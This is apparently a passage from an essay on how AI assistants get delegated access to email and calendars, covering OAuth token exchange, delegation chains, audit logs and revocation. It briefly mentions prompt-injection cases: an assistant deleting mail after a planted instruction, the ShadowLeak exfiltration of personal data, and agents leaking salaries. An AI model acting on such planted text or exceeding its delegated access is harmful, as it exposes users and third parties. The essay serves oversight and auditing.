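A bank's decision to turn away a visitor with a shotgun seems easier to justify than Amazon's decision to block a shopping agent. The agent may threaten nobody and still cost the shop money, for instance by ignoring its advertisements. If a platform can refuse agents for any reason, it can exclude one because it buys well for its user. But if the user's permission is enough to guarantee access, the platform has to admit even an agent that overloads its systems or that a planted instruction has taken over.

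The same case law is relevant to an assistant that keeps using Gmail's ordinary interface after 1 February 2027. *Power Ventures* also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the act. A developer who kept using the interface with Maya's grant and a working token would breach the addendum, but that alone would probably not be computer fraud. If Google told the developer to stop, or the developer got around a block on the application, the risk would increase sharply and Maya's permission would be a weak defence.

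Maya has a stronger claim to choose which assistant reads her mail than which one uses Amazon's store, because the mail is hers and she may have nowhere else to find an invoice. But her mailbox also holds other people's messages, and a misled agent can email strangers in her name. These risks support letting Google set security conditions, provided that they are public and Gemini has to meet them too, but not letting Google reject an assistant because Maya prefers it to Gemini.

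Companies may settle some of these disputes through payment deals before the courts rule. Parekh regards Google's gate as an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid, and compares it to talks in late November between Amazon and Meta over Meta's Muse agent. If companies reach such deals, a user's choice of agent could depend on which makers have agreed a price with the platform.

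## Identifying, auditing and disconnecting an agent

Suppose Maya finds an email thread with her landlord in her trash folder and doesn't remember deleting it. Her assistant could have deleted it, by mistake or because it followed a planted instruction. Maya needs to know who or what deleted the thread before she can complain or decide whether to disconnect the assistant.

Maya may not be able to tell from the account provider's log whether she or an agent made a request. South writes that services often log an agent's requests in the same way as the user's own. The problem is worst with agents that operate a browser. They work in a session where Maya has already signed in, so the provider sees only her account and her browser.

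An assistant connected through OAuth is easier to trace. Its token belongs to the client_id that its maker registered, so Google can tell its requests from those of Maya's browser. But the client_id identifies only the product, not the particular agent or decision behind a request. A request to delete a thread carries the same client_id whether Maya pressed Delete in the assistant's own app or an overnight job triggered the deletion on its own.

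Sharif (2026), in *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard built on OAuth, has no standard way to distinguish several agents working under one user's account. Participants at the IETF's November meeting discussed a similar gap, between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running copy, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

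A log that separated the user from the agent could settle disputes such as the one over who ordered Matt Smith's 72 eggs.

### Tokens that identify both the user and the agent

An on-behalf-of token identifies both the person who delegated access and the agent using it. A program can get one by exchanging another token for it. *RFC 8693*, the IETF standard for such exchanges by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. When an assistant acts for Maya, an impersonation token identifies only her, so the service that receives it can't tell the assistant from her. A delegation token also identifies the assistant and shows that it is acting for her.

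If Maya's provider supported this, the assistant might send the authorization server the following request. It is shortened, and the scope names are invented.

```
grant_type    = token-exchange
subject_token = (a token that represents Maya)
actor_token   = (a token that represents the assistant)
scope         = mail.read calendar.create
```

The server checks both tokens and decides whether the assistant may act for Maya. Her token can help by including a field called may_act, which lists who is allowed to do so. The new token would then contain something like this, with the time simplified:

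```json
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" },
  "scope": "mail.read calendar.create",
  "exp": "11:00"
}
```

The first line gives the subject, the person on whose behalf the request is made, and "act" gives the actor. If the provider logged both, an entry for the landlord's thread would show whether the assistant or Maya herself had acted.

The standard makes such a log possible but doesn't guarantee it. The actor token is optional, and without it the server can issue only an impersonation token. Even when the server receives an actor token, its policy determines whether the new token includes the actor. If it does, the new token shows that the assistant was using access Maya had given it, but not that she asked for the deletion.

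### Passing the task to a second agent

Suppose the assistant hands part of the job to a second agent, an invoice reader that only has to find the payment date. The reader exchanges the token it received for one of its own:

```json
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  },
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "exp": "10:15"
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the agent now doing the task, and the inner one identifies the agent that assigned it. Maya is still the subject. The reader no longer has the calendar permission, and its access ends 45 minutes earlier than the assistant's.

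This example follows scope attenuation, the principle that each step in a chain of delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. If M is everything Maya may do, A is what she lets the assistant do and R is what the assistant lets the reader do, then R ⊆ A ⊆ M. Expiry times and conditions should follow the same rule. If Maya forbids calendar guests, no agent further down the chain should be able to invite one.

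RFC 8693 allows a server to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to. A token can also list the chain of earlier agents, but the standard describes those entries as "informational only" and instructs services to ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. The chain can help someone investigate afterwards, but it doesn't restrict the agent using the token. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between recording a chain and narrowing access along it.

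South discusses two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that enforce the narrowing themselves. The holder of a macaroon adds a restriction and uses the old signature to compute a new one. The holder then passes on only the new signature, and nobody can feasibly recover the old one from it. So the next agent can add restrictions but can't remove any, and nobody has to contact the provider. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a chain in which each agent signs the permissions it passes on, and the checking software treats any request for wider authority as malformed.

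Even if every agent's access is narrow, a group of agents can do more than Maya intended. An agent that can read documents and another that can send email could together leak a document that neither could leak alone. Similarly, if Maya allows one new event and the assistant passes that permission to two agents, each could create an event without breaking its own limit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that narrow scopes can't determine which agent may use the last remaining unit. The agents therefore need a shared record of how much of the limit has been used.

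Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep delegations in a shared record of this kind, though it doesn't count units. Before an agent opens anything, their software checks three conditions:

- A person has permission to open the item.
- An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session that covers the item.

They prove that an agent gets access only if all three conditions hold. If Maya removed her link to the assistant, the invoice reader would fail the second condition at its next request, unless she had authorized the reader by another route.

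In simulated document stores and workplace chats, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, even with about 786,000 recorded relationships. In the largest cases, though, the average check took roughly twice as long as in the same system without agents. The guarantee covers only requests that pass through the checking software. It ensures that a chain of delegation exists, but not that each link is narrower than the one before. Ibrahim and Li leave it to each system's designers to define "narrower".

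### The state of the standards

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking three tokens. The first identifies the user, the second describes the agent, and the third, signed by the user, refers to both and authorizes the agent to act for her. This delegation token can include an expiry time, an address where services check whether she has revoked it, and an address where they report what the agent did. Maya could use the reporting address to collect records from her mail and calendar providers in one place, which OAuth doesn't let her do.

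No common format for delegation chains existed by early December 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) observes that existing specifications don't represent actors consistently across different kinds of token. McGuinness's proposal and Sharif's are individual drafts that no provider has to follow. Sharif's would give each agent a stable identifier and, optionally, a trust score from 0 to 100. Each issuer would decide how to calculate the score, so the same score might mean quite different things from different issuers.

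The OAuth working group met several times in September and planned more meetings for October to examine whether its old assumptions suit software agents. Flanagan (2026) cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal in the working group doesn't make it a standard. The IETF's November meeting included an exploratory session called AUDIT on tracing agents' delegation.

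According to *AI Identity* (2026), a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified the missing format as an obstacle for companies. NIST has since published two non-binding blog posts on agent identity, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Better identification can also reduce privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If her agent used one identifier everywhere, the services it contacted could combine their information about her. Using a different identifier for each service would make that harder. A dentist's booking system needs confirmation that the agent is allowed to act for a patient, but it doesn't need a record of the agent's flight searches.

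### Giving the agent its own account

An agent with its own account is easy to identify without any new standard. If Maya shared her calendar with such an account, the calendar could show that the assistant had created the payment event. The dentist would see the assistant's address on any message it sent, and Maya could end its access by unsharing the calendar.

The account identifies the agent but not the person it is working for. If Maya and her husband share an assistant, the calendar's log won't show which of them asked for a change. South describes a more serious version of this problem, where a finance chief's agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can see salaries because the chief can, and it may reveal them to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. An on-behalf-of token would at least record whose authority the agent had used, though it wouldn't stop the disclosure.

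If an assistant has a separate account, the user also needs to close it. South distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from de-provisioning, which removes its identity and everything attached to it. If Maya stopped paying for the assistant but left its account open, her folders could remain shared with it for years. A separate account is still probably the best choice today for a calendar, though not for her mailbox.

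### What an audit record must answer

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every significant action should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. It reviews 89 sources and concludes that few documented systems reliably achieve all three. The table shows what Maya would need to know about the invoice task and what Google's and Microsoft's ordinary audit logs offer organizations.

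| Question | Full answer for Maya | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The invoice reader, for the assistant, for Maya | User and application | User and application |
| Under which grant? | Permission to read mail, given on 3 March | Scopes, and when the user allowed them | Scopes used for each Graph request |
| For which task? | Finding the dentist's invoice | No field for this | No field for this |
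| What did it read? | Three messages, by identifier | Type and size of each request; separate logs cover messages and files | Individual messages, or only the folder when a program synchronizes it |
| What left? | Three messages to the assistant company; one date to the calendar | What the application received | What the application received |

Administrators can search these logs, and both companies keep most of them for about six months by default. Maya can check much less at home, because the account pages for personal users list connected apps and their permissions but not the messages each app has opened.

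The provider can't fill the remaining gaps alone because it never receives the instruction and can't see where the data go next. The assistant company has that information. In the ShadowLeak attack, Gmail's records could have shown that ChatGPT read some messages, but not that the personal details left through ChatGPT's web tool.

The assistant could link the two halves of the record by creating a random number for each instruction and attaching it to every request it sends Google for that instruction. Google could log the number beside the messages opened, and the assistant company could store it with the text of the instruction. Maya could then match the two without Google learning why she wanted the invoice. A faulty assistant might attach the wrong number, but Google's log would still show that the assistant had opened 400 messages to find one invoice.

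A complete record of delegation may not show what caused a mistake. If a forged invoice led the reader to the wrong date, every link in the delegation from Maya to the reader would still be valid. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend tracking where information came from as well as who passed on authority. The log should store message identifiers instead of copies, so that Daniel's biopsy results aren't exposed in another place.

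### Measuring excess access

A log also makes it possible to measure how much access an agent holds but doesn't use. A simple measure is the share of granted permissions that it never used during a period:

```
excess = 1 − (permissions used / permissions granted)
```

Suppose Maya's connection allows an assistant ten operations: searching, reading, sending and deleting mail; viewing, creating and changing events; and reading, changing and deleting files. In 30 days, the assistant only searches mail, reads mail and creates an event. Seven of the ten operations go unused, an excess of 70%. If she disconnects her files, four of the remaining seven are unused and the excess falls to 57%.

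The result depends heavily on what counts as one permission. The original connection needs only three scopes, one each for mail, calendar and files. The assistant used two of them, so counting by scope gives an excess of 33% for the same access.

Published figures need the same care. Microsoft reported in its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* that people and programs in cloud systems used just 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft had an interest in this result because it sold software for finding unused permissions. The figure also can't be applied to a personal account. Large cloud platforms offer tens of thousands of permissions, which administrators often assign in broad bundles, while using just one of Maya's ten operations would already give 10%.

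*Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev et al., 2022) analysed 447,238 workflows, which are scripts that automatically build or test software. It classed 99.8% of them as overprivileged because they could change their repository as well as read it. That mostly reflected GitHub's default setting at the time, and some of the workflows presumably did need to make changes. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in 2023. It is also much easier to work out what access a workflow needs, since it runs the same script each time, than what a general assistant needs. We can infer little about mailboxes from the percentage, but the default setting probably matters for them too.

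Counting unused permissions also misses some of the most serious problems:

- Reading mail counts as one used permission whether the assistant opens three messages or 20,000.
- An unused permission to send mail matters more than an unused permission to view events, but the measure treats them alike.
- A permission used for two minutes counts as used for the whole month.
- An assistant that deletes Maya's mail without being asked has now used its deletion permission, so its excess falls from 70% to 60%.

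The last problem arises because the measure compares access with use when it should compare access with need. MiniScope compared access with need for ChatGPT's Gmail connector, and by its counts the excess was 36%, regardless of how users behaved. The unused share is still a useful prompt for review. If the assistant hasn't sent an email in a year, Maya can reasonably ask why it still has permission to send them.

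### What disconnecting leaves behind

When Maya disconnects the assistant from Gmail, Google cancels its refresh token, so the assistant can no longer obtain new access. Tokens that other agents obtained through an exchange may keep working. RFC 8693 creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and lets providers decide whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one. If the invoice reader received a one-hour token at 10:55 and Maya disconnected the assistant at 11:00, the reader might still be able to open her mail until 11:55.

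Short token lifetimes reduce this risk. One token in the standard's examples lasts 60 seconds. South suggests limiting the number of operations as well, because a fast agent can do a lot in a minute. A token limited to five messages can expose no more than that, even if it is revoked late.

Tokens that agents narrow among themselves are harder to revoke because the provider may not know they exist. *AgentCap* addresses this by rechecking every link in the delegation chain each time an agent uses a token, which gives up some of the independence that makes such tokens attractive.

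An agent may also have more than one route to the same mailbox. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that can revoke a single link while a shared agent keeps access through any other valid path. If two of Maya's assistants used the same invoice reader, disconnecting one assistant would leave the reader with access through the other. She may want this, but the confirmation page should show that the reader still has access.

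Companies can also notify each other when access ends. South describes the Shared Signals Framework, which sends security events between services almost immediately, and OpenID Provider Commands, which let a sign-in provider tell another service to end a user's session. Google already offers developers a service, Cross-Account Protection, that notifies them when a user's tokens are revoked. These signals help only if the recipient acts on them, and they mainly cover sessions, credentials and accounts rather than data the recipient has already copied.

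Disconnecting an assistant can't recall emails it has already sent, and deleting the data it collected is a separate step. Google's new terms require developers to delete Workspace data when a user disconnects, and Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires a company that erases personal data to tell everyone it gave the data to. Both requirements are difficult to meet if the company hasn't tracked where its data came from. If the assistant saved the note "Daniel is waiting for test results" without recording that it came from Gmail, disconnecting Gmail won't identify the note for deletion.

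People often forget connected apps, so access should also end automatically. Google's six-month limit affects only idle tokens, so an assistant that runs every day never reaches it. Facebook adopted a better test in 2018, based on the person's own activity, when it began cutting off an app's access to people's data if they hadn't used the app for three months. A scheduled job would need an exception, since Maya might want her invoices recorded for years without opening the assistant. She could get an occasional message listing the events it had created, with a button to stop it, so she would know it was still running.

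### Who could check on Maya's behalf

Companies have administrators to read their logs, but Maya has nobody to read hers. The company that makes her assistant knows the most about her tasks, but it would be checking its own work. Google has an independent record of what the assistant opened and could warn her about unusual activity. Google should apply the same tests to its own assistant, Gemini, and let her see the records behind any warning.

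She could use another program to do the checking. If that program needed to read her messages, she would have a second standing connection to her mailbox just to supervise the first. A provider could avoid this by offering a scope that covers only the access log. The checker could then see that an assistant had opened 400 messages without seeing their contents.

European law gives Maya a slower alternative. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a bank's customer was entitled to know when and why its staff had looked up his data, though not usually which employees. She could ask her assistant's maker the same questions about her mail, and Daniel could ask about his messages. She could also authorize a non-profit group such as noyb to complain to a regulator for her under Article 80 of the GDPR. The answers would depend on what the company had logged.

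Consumer organizations could test assistants without using anyone's real mail. A tester could fill a mailbox with invented messages, including an invoice, a friend's diagnosis and a link that reports when something opens it. She would connect several assistants, give each the same request and compare what they opened, kept and sent elsewhere. After disconnecting them, she could ask each one about the diagnosis. Maya would learn which assistants tend to read more than they need and which could still recall the diagnosis after being disconnected, though the test wouldn't explain what happened to the landlord's thread.
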